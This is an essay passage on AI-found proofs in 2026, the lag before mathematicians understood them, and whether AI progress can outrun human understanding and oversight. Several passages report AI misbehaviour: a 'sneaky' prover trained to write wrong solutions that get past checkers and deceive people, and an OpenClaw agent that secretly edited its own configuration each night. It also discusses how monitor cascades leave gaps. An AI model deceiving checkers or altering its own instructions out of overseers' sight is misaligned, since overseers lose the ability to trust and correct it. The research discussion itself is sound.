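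OpenAI also released a 166-page paper written by AI. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper didn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or explain how its ideas might apply elsewhere. He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper". He had been working on the problem with Alpöge and was in a dispute with OpenAI over credit. He was also unhappy with his own AI-assisted papers, but said that at least the introduction contained all the key ideas.

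The Lean proof may have helped these readers less than it seemed to. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a reader stuck on a step in the written proof cannot assume that Lean's kernel has checked that step.

In late October, after a lag of about seven weeks, the mathematician Scott Armstrong reported that experts had largely grasped the ideas of the proof. This is one mathematician's judgment of what a group of specialists understood, and "largely" means there may still have been gaps. His report is compatible with the earlier complaints, which were made after two weeks and were about how badly the paper was written, not whether anyone could ever follow the argument. The specialists could also study the strategy in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's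 own papers, which gave them a head start.

It is less clear whether the field will benefit. On 3 September, before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He argued that the answer itself would hardly change weather forecasting or engineering, since practical fluid simulation is already mature, and that most of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while solving it. Understanding a finished proof recovers some of that value, but it is too early to tell whether it leads to as many new methods as solving the problem would.

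### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula, $\mathrm{li}(x)$, estimates how many primes there are up to $x$. If $\pi(x)$ is the true number, the hypothesis is equivalent to

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|\leq C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

for some constant $C$ and all $x$ from 2 upwards. Bernhard Riemann stated it in terms of the zeros of the zeta function, the points where this function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all of them should lie on a single line in the complex plane, where the real part is exactly one half.

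On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and had no readable paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The statement ends with the expectation that later work will explain the new ideas.

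A written version existed, but Alpöge thought it too unreadable to publish. He announced its length as more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, reading it would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

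That same day Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them. The first was a human-readable proof that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. The second was a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, whose paper was technically readable but still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof was last. Alpöge had worked on all three with AI, so AI involvement alone does not determine how legible a proof is. The work people put into the writing must explain some of the difference, and the difficulty of the mathematics probably explains more.

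#### What people had explained by early December

Explanations began to appear within hours. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and identifies one hard estimate, followed by two steps that mathematicians understand well.

The estimate concerns a weighted combination of sums over primes, $G(x)$. For any small $\varepsilon$, the proof shows that

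$$G(x)\leq x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$$

at every point of certain ranges from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, where $Y$ can be as large as one likes. The next step rules out zeros to the right of the line. A zero with real part $\beta$ would make the sum swing by roughly $x^\beta$. At $x=10^{12}$ a zero with real part 0.6 would produce swings of about 16 million, while $\sqrt{x}$ is only 1 million. As $x$ grows, such swings would eventually break the limit. The last step uses symmetry. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

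People could therefore soon understand how the estimate implies the hypothesis, but most of the work is in proving the estimate. That proof uses chains of about $\sqrt{x}$ "theta lifts", a construction from a highly technical part of number theory. Rubinstein (2026) published a 164-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, on 21 November and expanded it to 265 pages the next day, with help from Claude and two other AI tools. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen smaller statements in classical terms but does not fully prove any of them.

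On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also made a more readable version with 300,000 lines. By the next day, six kernels had accepted the shorter version. Most of the original lines were evidently unnecessary, so the length of a first AI proof is a poor measure of how much people will have to learn. But the shorter proof is still code, and Claude helped to shorten it, so the reduction is weaker evidence of human understanding than the simpler proofs about 3-SAT are.

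On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). The next day, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that builds on Alpöge's proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. It shows how the hypothesis follows from an average over primes and simplifies the form of the remaining estimate. Like Rubinstein, Holtz leaves the central arithmetic bound unproved. After two weeks, there was still no complete account that a person could read from start to finish.

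Alpöge expected others to simplify the proof very quickly, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, according to Torres's summary, expected that distilling its ideas would take years.

### Comparing the lags

| Result | Released | Correctness confirmed | Evidence of understanding | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | 20 July | Same day | Tao's explanation the next day | 1 day |
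| Navier–Stokes blowup | 8 September | In Lean at release | Armstrong's report in late October | About 7 weeks |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | 5 October | By the paper's two authors | The authors' own simplified proof | None after release |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | 26 October | In Lean at release | Simpler proofs by other researchers | Days |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | 21 November | Partial guides; central estimate unexplained | More than 2 weeks so far |

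The lags seem to depend more on the form of a result than on when in the year it appeared. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came seven weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, but people understood the refutation much faster. Readers can try out a single explicit map or algorithm, while a long proof requires them to keep track of hundreds of intermediate claims.

How easily people can follow a proof also depends on how familiar its methods are. The Navier–Stokes agents extended a strategy that specialists already knew, but the Riemann proof draws on so much of modern number theory that few people have the background to follow all of it. Researchers can sometimes make up for missing background by working on an easier related problem. After a proof appeared that ruled out Siegel zeroes, a possible kind of exception to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, *An experimental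 AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposed in October that people explore the argument through the related tenth discriminant problem and use AI to improve their understanding instead of replacing it.

The table doesn't use the same standard of understanding in every case. Tao's post shows that one exceptional mathematician could explain the Jacobian counterexample after a day, while Armstrong's report is about a community of specialists. The Navier–Stokes lag might be shorter if the first good explanation counted in every case, and all the lags would be longer if most researchers in the field had to understand the result.

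These are also some of the most famous problems in their fields, so they attracted the best readers. In October OpenAI released 377 results at once, most of them from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* article that Torres summarises. In mid-November Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the full set of Lean checks on many of these results. Some may be easy to understand but still unread. The average lag in the table is therefore probably shorter than the average for AI mathematics as a whole.

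### Whether an unexplained proof is a solution

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argued in *After Math* that the company had produced an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share, connect with what they already know, and use to make progress. The two used to go together because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas, but AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible.

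In their view, a genuine proof must be both. They point out that an intelligible argument with gaps can also hold a field back, because others cannot safely build on it and have little incentive to fill in the details. For example, on the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. People could read it, but some soon reported possible problems and no checker had certified it, so its correctness was uncertain. De Toffoli and Duede also appeal to the purpose of the Millennium Prizes. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers them, explains that a proof matters because it "gives not only certitude, but also understanding".

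In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add an argument about trust. Readers of an ordinary proof can in principle work through it themselves and believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. Nobody can do this with 17 million lines of code. This argument seems weaker than the one about insight. As De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, mathematicians already rely on colleagues for results outside their own fields. Written proofs also often contain mistakes. Anyone can rerun the Lean checks or write another checker, although the checks cannot explain why the theorem is true.

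The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), takes the opposite view of the release in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. He agrees that understanding is the goal, but he thinks a proof is now clearly separate from its author's understanding of it. The mathematician Brian Conrad had called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash. He compares the proof to a book that Alpöge took off the shelf in a vast library, although he later accepted that this comparison gives Alpöge too little credit. Now that everyone has the proof, he argues, they can try to understand it, and "the work on RH can begin".

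A reader of Calegari's post compared the situation to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians accept even though nobody understands the entire proof. The comparison is only partly apt, because each part of that proof, which is spread over many papers, had human authors who understood it, while there may be parts of the Riemann proof that nobody understands yet.

A better argument for accepting the proof immediately is that people can use a theorem without following its proof. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these became unconditional on 20 November. An unreadable proof doesn't hinder researchers who use these results, but those who hoped to adapt its methods to another problem have to wait.

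This disagreement is partly about what "solved" means. Both sides accept that the theorems are true and that people should try to understand them. On Calegari's view, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, while on De Toffoli and Duede's view, the problem was solved sometime in the following weeks, if Armstrong is right about how much experts now understand.

The more substantial question is whether anyone will explain an answer once it is known. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, worries that mathematicians will have too little incentive to do so. They have traditionally earned credit for new proofs, which served as a proxy for new understanding. If AI can produce proofs without understanding, that proxy becomes less useful, so Sanderson proposes giving similar credit for original explanations that show where an idea comes from. The rush to explain the Riemann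 proof suggests that mathematicians need no extra incentive for the most famous problem in their subject. The hundreds of lesser results from October would be a better test of whether they need one.

### Why these proofs do not settle the question of open-endedness

A proof checker accepts or rejects finished proofs. It is not an observer in Hughes and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't predict the next proof and so has no loss. It treats the millionth proof exactly as it would have treated the first. A program that printed proofs of $1+1=2$, $1+2=3$, $1+3=4$ and so on could run forever and pass every check without producing anything interesting. Passing the check therefore shows that a proof is correct, but not that it is novel or learnable to anyone.

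The AI models that found the proofs could be observers, but nobody measured whether the results were novel or learnable to them. When 10,000 copies of a model take 88 hours to find a proof, the model may have assigned the key step a very low probability at the start, or it may have assigned it a high probability and needed the time for the details. The five results in the table would make a poor sequence for testing learnability because they came from different models at two companies, and knowing the Jacobian counterexample probably wouldn't help anyone predict how a fluid can blow up.

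The lags do not measure human learnability either, because the definition ignores speed. The closest thing to evidence that people can predict such proofs is Tao's remark that the Navier–Stokes proof of 20 November followed one of the paths experts had expected. That path was to build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. Tao doesn't say whether any earlier AI proof had helped the experts predict this general strategy.

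## Whether progress judged by an AI can outrun human understanding

Experts took about seven weeks to grasp the main ideas of the Navier–Stokes proof, and nobody had fully explained the Riemann proof two weeks after it appeared. As AI improves, delays like these could stay about the same, or they could grow until people never catch up. How much that matters depends on what people need to do with an artifact, because they can often use things they do not understand.

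### Four abilities and three ways to fall behind

Suppose an AI designs a battery. An engineer can check the design by building the battery and measuring how much charge it holds. She can follow the design if she can explain why the battery holds that much, and she can reuse it if she can fit the battery into a car. She can predict the AI's designs if studying its earlier batteries helps her guess what the next one will look like. Building on the design takes a mixture of these abilities, since she has to know why it works and guess which changes would improve it.

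People can have one of these abilities without the others. They checked the Riemann proof within a day and could reuse the theorem at once, but they could not follow the whole proof. Someone who often plays against a chess program may be able to predict its habits without knowing the reasons for them. Hughes and colleagues define learnability only in terms of prediction, so a system can be learnable for people who cannot follow its artifacts.

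"Outrun" can also mean several things. With a fixed lag, people understand every artifact, but always some time after it appears. With a growing backlog, artifacts arrive faster than people can understand them. With a permanent ceiling, people would never understand some artifacts, however long they had. The table compares a lag with a backlog for an AI that produces 20 results a week.

| Results that people understand | Waiting after 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
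|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 a week, each 7 weeks after release | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 5 a week | 780 | 1,560 | 7,800 |

As with the unexplained detector designs, the backlog doesn't require a ceiling on human understanding, since every result could be understandable. If people take the results in order, one released at the end of the first year has 780 ahead of it and waits three years. The backlog can also grow faster even if people learn to understand results more quickly. If the AI goes from producing 20 results a week to 40, and people go from understanding 5 a week to 10, the backlog grows by 30 a week instead of 15, although people still understand a quarter of the results.

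A raw count of results can overstate a backlog, because one general theorem may make dozens of earlier results redundant, and people could read only the five most important results each week. But to pick those five, somebody has to know roughly what the other 15 contain, and results that build on one another are hard to read out of order.

### The argument

The argument that AI could leave people behind has three premises:

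1. A model observer can find artifacts novel and learnable after people no longer can.
2. A system steered by that observer will keep producing such artifacts.
3. People cannot catch up, even with help.

If all three are true, progress as the AI measures it outruns human understanding. The argument does not require a ceiling on what people can understand, because a backlog that they cannot clear would also keep them from catching up. But it must specify which ability people lose. Novelty and learnability concern prediction, and people who can no longer predict a system's artifacts may still be able to check and reuse each one.

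### Whether models inherit human limits

Language models learn from human writing what people find interesting, which may seem to keep them close to what people can understand. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people find the policies of game-playing programs such as AlphaGo novel and learnable largely because people invented the games. A model that relies on human concepts might stop finding new structure at about the same point as people do.

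A model trained on human data can still go beyond human limits. The image classifiers in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments learned from ordinary photographs with human labels, but they relied on patterns that people overlook.

A model can also answer a question people care about in a way they cannot follow. Biologists try to explain a cancer by its mechanism, meaning how genes, proteins and other parts interact, and they can only grasp a mechanism with a limited number of parts. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) points out that machine-learning models tend to perform better with more features. The best models therefore have too many features for biologists to turn into a mechanism, even when the biologists chose the question and the data.

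A model observer therefore seems able to follow a sequence further than people can. The earlier example of a sequence whose patterns get harder at each stage shows how this could happen, and the differences in memory and computing power make it likely for some systems. But nobody has yet had people and a model predict the same long sequence, so it is unclear in which fields their predictions would diverge, or how soon.

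### Whether people still choose what AI produces

People decide which systems to build, pay for and use, so a model that steers a search does not control it alone. Ratti describes the many decisions scientists make when they build a model, including how to define the problem, which data to select and how to measure success. Someone who trains a tumour classifier, for example, has to decide whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. Ratti concludes that scientists keep at least partial control even when they cannot interpret what happens inside the model.

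Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, took a similar view in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that the people who control AI will largely determine whether it benefits or damages their field. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Cowen (2026) objects that they give no argument for this.

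Even if people stay in control, they may not choose what they can understand. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Levent Doğan of LMU Munich points out that AI companies have commercial aims, and that universities have for decades rewarded mathematicians for publishing as much as possible. He finds it strange to reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, writes that mathematicians have different motives. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others try to understand in order to solve problems, and he thinks mathematics has benefited from having both.

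A tool can also change what its users aim for. Ratti gives the example of biologists who want to explain cancers but have models that can only classify them. As they rely more on these models, they start to prioritize classifying cancers well over explaining them well.

People's choices may also have less effect than they appear to. Suppose a model narrows 10,000 candidate designs down to 10, and people choose one of those. Picking one design from 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits of information, and the model has supplied about 10 of those bits. If it has discarded every design that people could understand, they can only choose among designs they can't.

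The system may still stop producing novel and learnable artifacts. POET will eventually level off, and the solver in Liu and colleagues' self-play experiment got worse. Hughes and colleagues also warn that in a field as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system might end up pursuing obscure theorems, which would give funders a reason to intervene.

The premise would be safer if it were only that such a system may keep going. Few people would pay for artifacts that nobody can check or use, so human choices should limit their number. Those choices do much less to limit artifacts that work but that nobody can understand.

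### Whether AI can help people catch up

The models that make discoveries may also be able to explain them. Schneider (2026) reports in *Headlines and inside stories* that Gowers expects the poor write-ups of AI proofs to be a temporary annoyance. Go professionals and chess grandmasters have already improved after studying AI play.

#### Training models to write for weaker checkers

Developers can also train a model to produce work that a less capable reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using a game between models. They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that a small verifier model would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that it would accept. They then trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and repeated the cycle.

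As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The training therefore also produced a model that was better at deceiving people, and a developer who uses this method has to know which kind of model wrote a solution.

The prover also became less accurate than a model trained only to give correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved 60% of the school mathematics problems in the test, while the other model solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

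Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. If $v(x,z)$ is the score between 0 and 1 that the verifier gives to a solution $z$ of problem $x$, the translations are checkable when some verifier meets two conditions:

- **Completeness:** $v(x,z)=1$ whenever $z$ is a translation with the correct answer.
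- **Soundness:** $v(x,z')=0$ for every solution $z'$ with a wrong answer, including any written to deceive.

The translator must also be faithful, meaning it keeps the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong. In a test on 1,024 school mathematics problems, it kept the answer 99.8% of the time. The solver was correct on 57.0% of the problems and the translations on 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A single prover trained much like Kirchner and colleagues' scored 22.3%, although Kim and Lee note that this may be partly because it could not reason before writing its solution.

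They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, but observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. They also proved that the translator is faithful and checkable exactly when the game reaches an equilibrium. However, the proof allows for a perfect verifier, which could work out every answer without reading the explanation, so even an unreadable solution would meet both conditions. Any gain in legibility must come from using a weak verifier in practice, and the theorem does not show how weak it can be.

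In the experiment, the solver had 7 billion parameters and the verifier 1.5 billion, and both worked on school mathematics. The gap between a research proof and what its readers can follow may be much wider.

#### What explanations can change

Better explanations could clear a backlog if they saved enough time. In the example of 20 results a week, people would keep up if explanations let them understand each result in a quarter of the time. They would fall behind again if the AI's output then grew faster than the explanations improved.

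Explanations could also overcome some apparent limits on human understanding. They could help when a pattern is hard to find but easy to use, but not when people couldn't apply even a full description of it. Hughes and colleagues consider software that would explain an open-ended system automatically. They point out that its explanations would have to improve as the system's artifacts became more complex, so the software would need to be what the physicist David Deutsch calls a universal explainer.

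Reading an explanation may also teach people less than working on the problem. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He looked at the differences between successive cubes, then at the differences between those differences:

$$1,\ 8,\ 27,\ 64,\ 125\quad\to\quad 7,\ 19,\ 37,\ 61\quad\to\quad 12,\ 18,\ 24\quad\to\quad 6,\ 6.$$

He noticed that for $n$th powers this process always ends in a row where every number is $n!$. He did not prove the theorem, but noticing the pattern helped him understand difference sequences much better when he later learned about them. Cowen expects economics to lose a similar kind of understanding. If people can get the right answer from an AI, fewer economists may know the subject's central ideas. AI could then help each person understand faster but also lead fewer people to try.

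There is a realistic danger that AI will produce results faster than people can understand them, especially now that OpenAI has released hundreds of mathematical results at once. The claim that people could not catch up even with help is unproven, and the case for it is weaker because nobody has tried for long to explain the artifacts that people find hardest.

### Whether an assisted observer understands or trusts

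An assisted observer, a person who judges artifacts with an AI's help, could copy the AI's predictions. Their loss table would then be identical to the AI's, so they would appear to have caught up and the system would count as learnable for them, even if they understood nothing.

Researchers could detect this by taking the assistant away. Suppose a person's loss on a later artifact is 2.0 bits before they get help and 1.0 bit with the assistant. If their loss on a similar artifact is then 1.9 bits without the assistant, they have learned very little, whereas a loss of 1.2 bits would suggest that they had learned most of what the assistant could show them.

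Another test is whether people notice when the assistant is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, of which it answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. People who could see the AI's top two answers did much better than unassisted people on the questions it got right, but no better on those it got wrong. Those who saw a wrong answer adopted it more than half the time. In another condition, people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. They scored 25.1 percentage points lower on the questions the AI got right, but did not show the same sign of relying on it too much.

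An average score can hide people's inability to spot an AI assistant's mistakes. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, people who always accept its answers will score 90% even if they can't spot a single mistake. Researchers therefore need to report separately how people do when the assistant is wrong.

Explanations do not necessarily solve the problem. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were true. Those who read a language model's explanation relied on and trusted the AI more than those who had only the source document, but they did not trust the explanation any more than the others trusted the document. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper suggests that people can mistake the ease of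 reading a fluent explanation for understanding.

Some forms of AI help work better than others. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also cites evidence that people judge their own abilities better when an explanation shows how their reasoning differs from the model's. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too much on a fact-checking assistant when they saw its full output. Showing them two contrasting outputs, as in a debate, seemed to reduce this overreliance. A system designed to keep people informed could therefore explain an artifact and also present the best case against it.

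### Methods that exceed human abilities

Philosophers discussed this problem before language models existed. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) argued that computational science uses methods that "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Computers had become better authorities than people on some questions, so people needed ways to evaluate methods that exceeded their own abilities. He called this the anthropocentric predicament.

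Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of this. A lag or a backlog involves the weaker kind of opacity, since people could still learn what they are missing. A ceiling resembles essential opacity, but Humphreys' standard is easier to meet. He counts most computer simulations as essentially opaque because nobody can examine every step, even though scientists may understand the equations and the results quite well.

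He also objected to arguments about what people could do "in principle". A weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting, even if its answer were correct. Human understanding can also come too late to be useful. If officials have to decide within a year whether to allow a new technology, an explanation that reaches them after three years in a backlog can't help them decide.

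Ratti replies that Humphreys' pessimism applies only to some goals. He measures control over a scientific method by how well its results meet the field's standards and how well scientists can trace the steps that produced them. Biologists who want to understand the mechanism of a cancer lose control when the model is opaque. Those who only want to classify tumours can still judge the model's classes by comparing them with laboratory and clinical measurements.

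People also rely on one another without full understanding. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) notes that human minds are often opaque to each other, and sometimes to themselves. But people have long experience of each other's mistakes, whereas a model can fail in unfamiliar ways. Ratti mentions models that classify medical images using non-medical information accidentally left in the images. Such a model can score well in tests and then fail at a hospital whose images lack that information.

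How much people need to understand depends on how soon they can check the results. Schneider, who works on climate models, points out that people can trust an AI weather forecast because they can compare it with the weather the next day. Engineers designing an aircraft have to rely on predictions before anyone can fly it, and cities build storm drains for rainfall that may not come for decades. Schneider argues that in these cases people need a chain of reasoning from assumptions to prediction, with links they can test separately.

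In mathematics, people may lose the ability to follow proofs but can still check them with software. If "legibility" means being able to check a result, the argument that AI will outrun people is much weaker there. Where a direct test comes too late, people have to follow the reasoning to check it, so when they fall behind in following it, they also fall behind in checking it.

### Which observer should count for safety

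Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want artifacts that people value, and also for safety. People cannot supervise a system unless they understand, at least in part, why its new artifacts matter. Hughes and colleagues therefore want designers to build systems that help people understand these artifacts, for example by making teaching part of the system's goal. They add that the system should draw attention to unexpected and possibly important artifacts, since people may not know what to look for.

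They nevertheless allow any observer in the definition, for three reasons. The definition can then cover biological evolution, which is not centred on people. Researchers can also use it to think about AI that exceeds human abilities, and to ask whether a system is open-ended for any observer at all, as with the noisy televisions. These reasons are compatible with giving people priority. A model observer might even help protect people by revealing a pattern in a sequence that looks like noise to them.

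#### Why one safe artifact is weak evidence about the next

Sheth and colleagues, who presented their paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argue that developers cannot establish the safety of an open-ended system once and for all. If $M_t$ is what the observer has learned by time $t$ and $h$ measures harm, the observer estimates the risk from a later artifact as

$$R_t(A_{t'})=\mathbb{E}\big[h(A_{t'})\mid M_t\big].$$

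The artifact is acceptably safe if this risk is no more than a limit, $\epsilon$. Safety certification fails if a still later artifact exceeds the limit:

$$\exists\,t<t'<t^*:\ R_t(A_{t'})\leq\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon.$$

Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of a serious accident. After seeing ten artifacts, an observer estimates the risk at 0.5% for the 11th and 3% for the 100th. Approving the 11th would be reasonable, but it would not justify approving the 100th.

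The observer in this example knows that the 100th artifact is dangerous. The formula leaves out a worse case, in which the observer's estimate stays low but the artifact does serious harm. Novelty makes this case more likely, because there will always be later artifacts that the observer predicts less well, but not certain, since the unpredictable part of an artifact may be harmless.

Sheth and colleagues also cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly change to its own configuration file, adding new instructions for itself. People noticed the change in its behaviour only after two weeks. The instructions were presumably easy to read, so people missed the change because they hadn't looked, rather than because they couldn't have understood it.

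To help people keep up, Sheth and colleagues suggest a complexity budget, which would limit how quickly artifacts appear or how much each one differs from the last. A limit of five results a week would prevent the backlog in the earlier example, but the system would produce 15 fewer results a week. Limiting the size of each change would make individual steps easier to follow, but after enough small steps people could still forget the early ones, like the reader of Wikipedia.

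They also suggest that monitors that are cheap to run could screen every artifact and pass the worrying ones to more capable supervisors. People at the top of such a system would see only what the monitors passed on, so someone would have to check a random sample of the rest.

In their view, these trade-offs are unavoidable, because improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, whose users shared more than 5,400 add-ons within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This shows that security can lag behind rapid growth, but not that it always must. A better checking tool might improve safety without slowing anything down.

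#### Experts, average people and societies

Whether progress judged by an AI can outrun human understanding depends on whether "human" means an average person, an expert or a whole society. Science outran the average person's understanding long before AI, since most people cannot follow a modern physics paper. For experts, the answer varies by field and by how many experts there are.

A society can understand more than any of its members. In Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind also cites the classification of finite simple groups. He thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI produces, and he considers it normal to build on theorems one has not fully digested.

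Dividing the work leaves gaps in understanding, however. Suppose four groups of experts each understand five of the week's 20 results. Together they cover all 20, but only 40 of the 190 pairs of results fall within a single group. If two results are dangerous only in combination, there is a good chance that no group understands both. Humphreys also distinguished dividing work among people from handing part of it to a computer, in which case nobody may understand that part.

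For safety, experts have to recognise a danger, and officials then have to understand it well enough to act in time. Sheth and colleagues also want the public to have a say in whether to deploy open-ended systems, which requires people to understand the likely consequences but not every artifact.

#### When a system stops being open-ended for people

A system that people can no longer learn from is, by definition, no longer open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues accept this, and it supports their view that a useful open-ended system must stay understandable. But the definition does not limit what the system can do. If a team of chemists stops getting better at predicting the designs of a system that invents chemicals after the 500th, the system is no longer open-ended for them, but it still produces the same 501st chemical as it would have if they had kept improving.

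A growing backlog of unread artifacts may not change whether the system counts as open-ended. If people read every artifact in order, each one may still help them predict the next, so the system remains learnable for them even as they fall years behind its latest output.

The choice of definition could therefore affect which systems are audited. Sheth and colleagues want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended AI. If a law defined such AI by what people can learn from it, a system would become exempt once people could no longer follow where it was heading. Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the requirement on what the system can do, regardless of who observes it.
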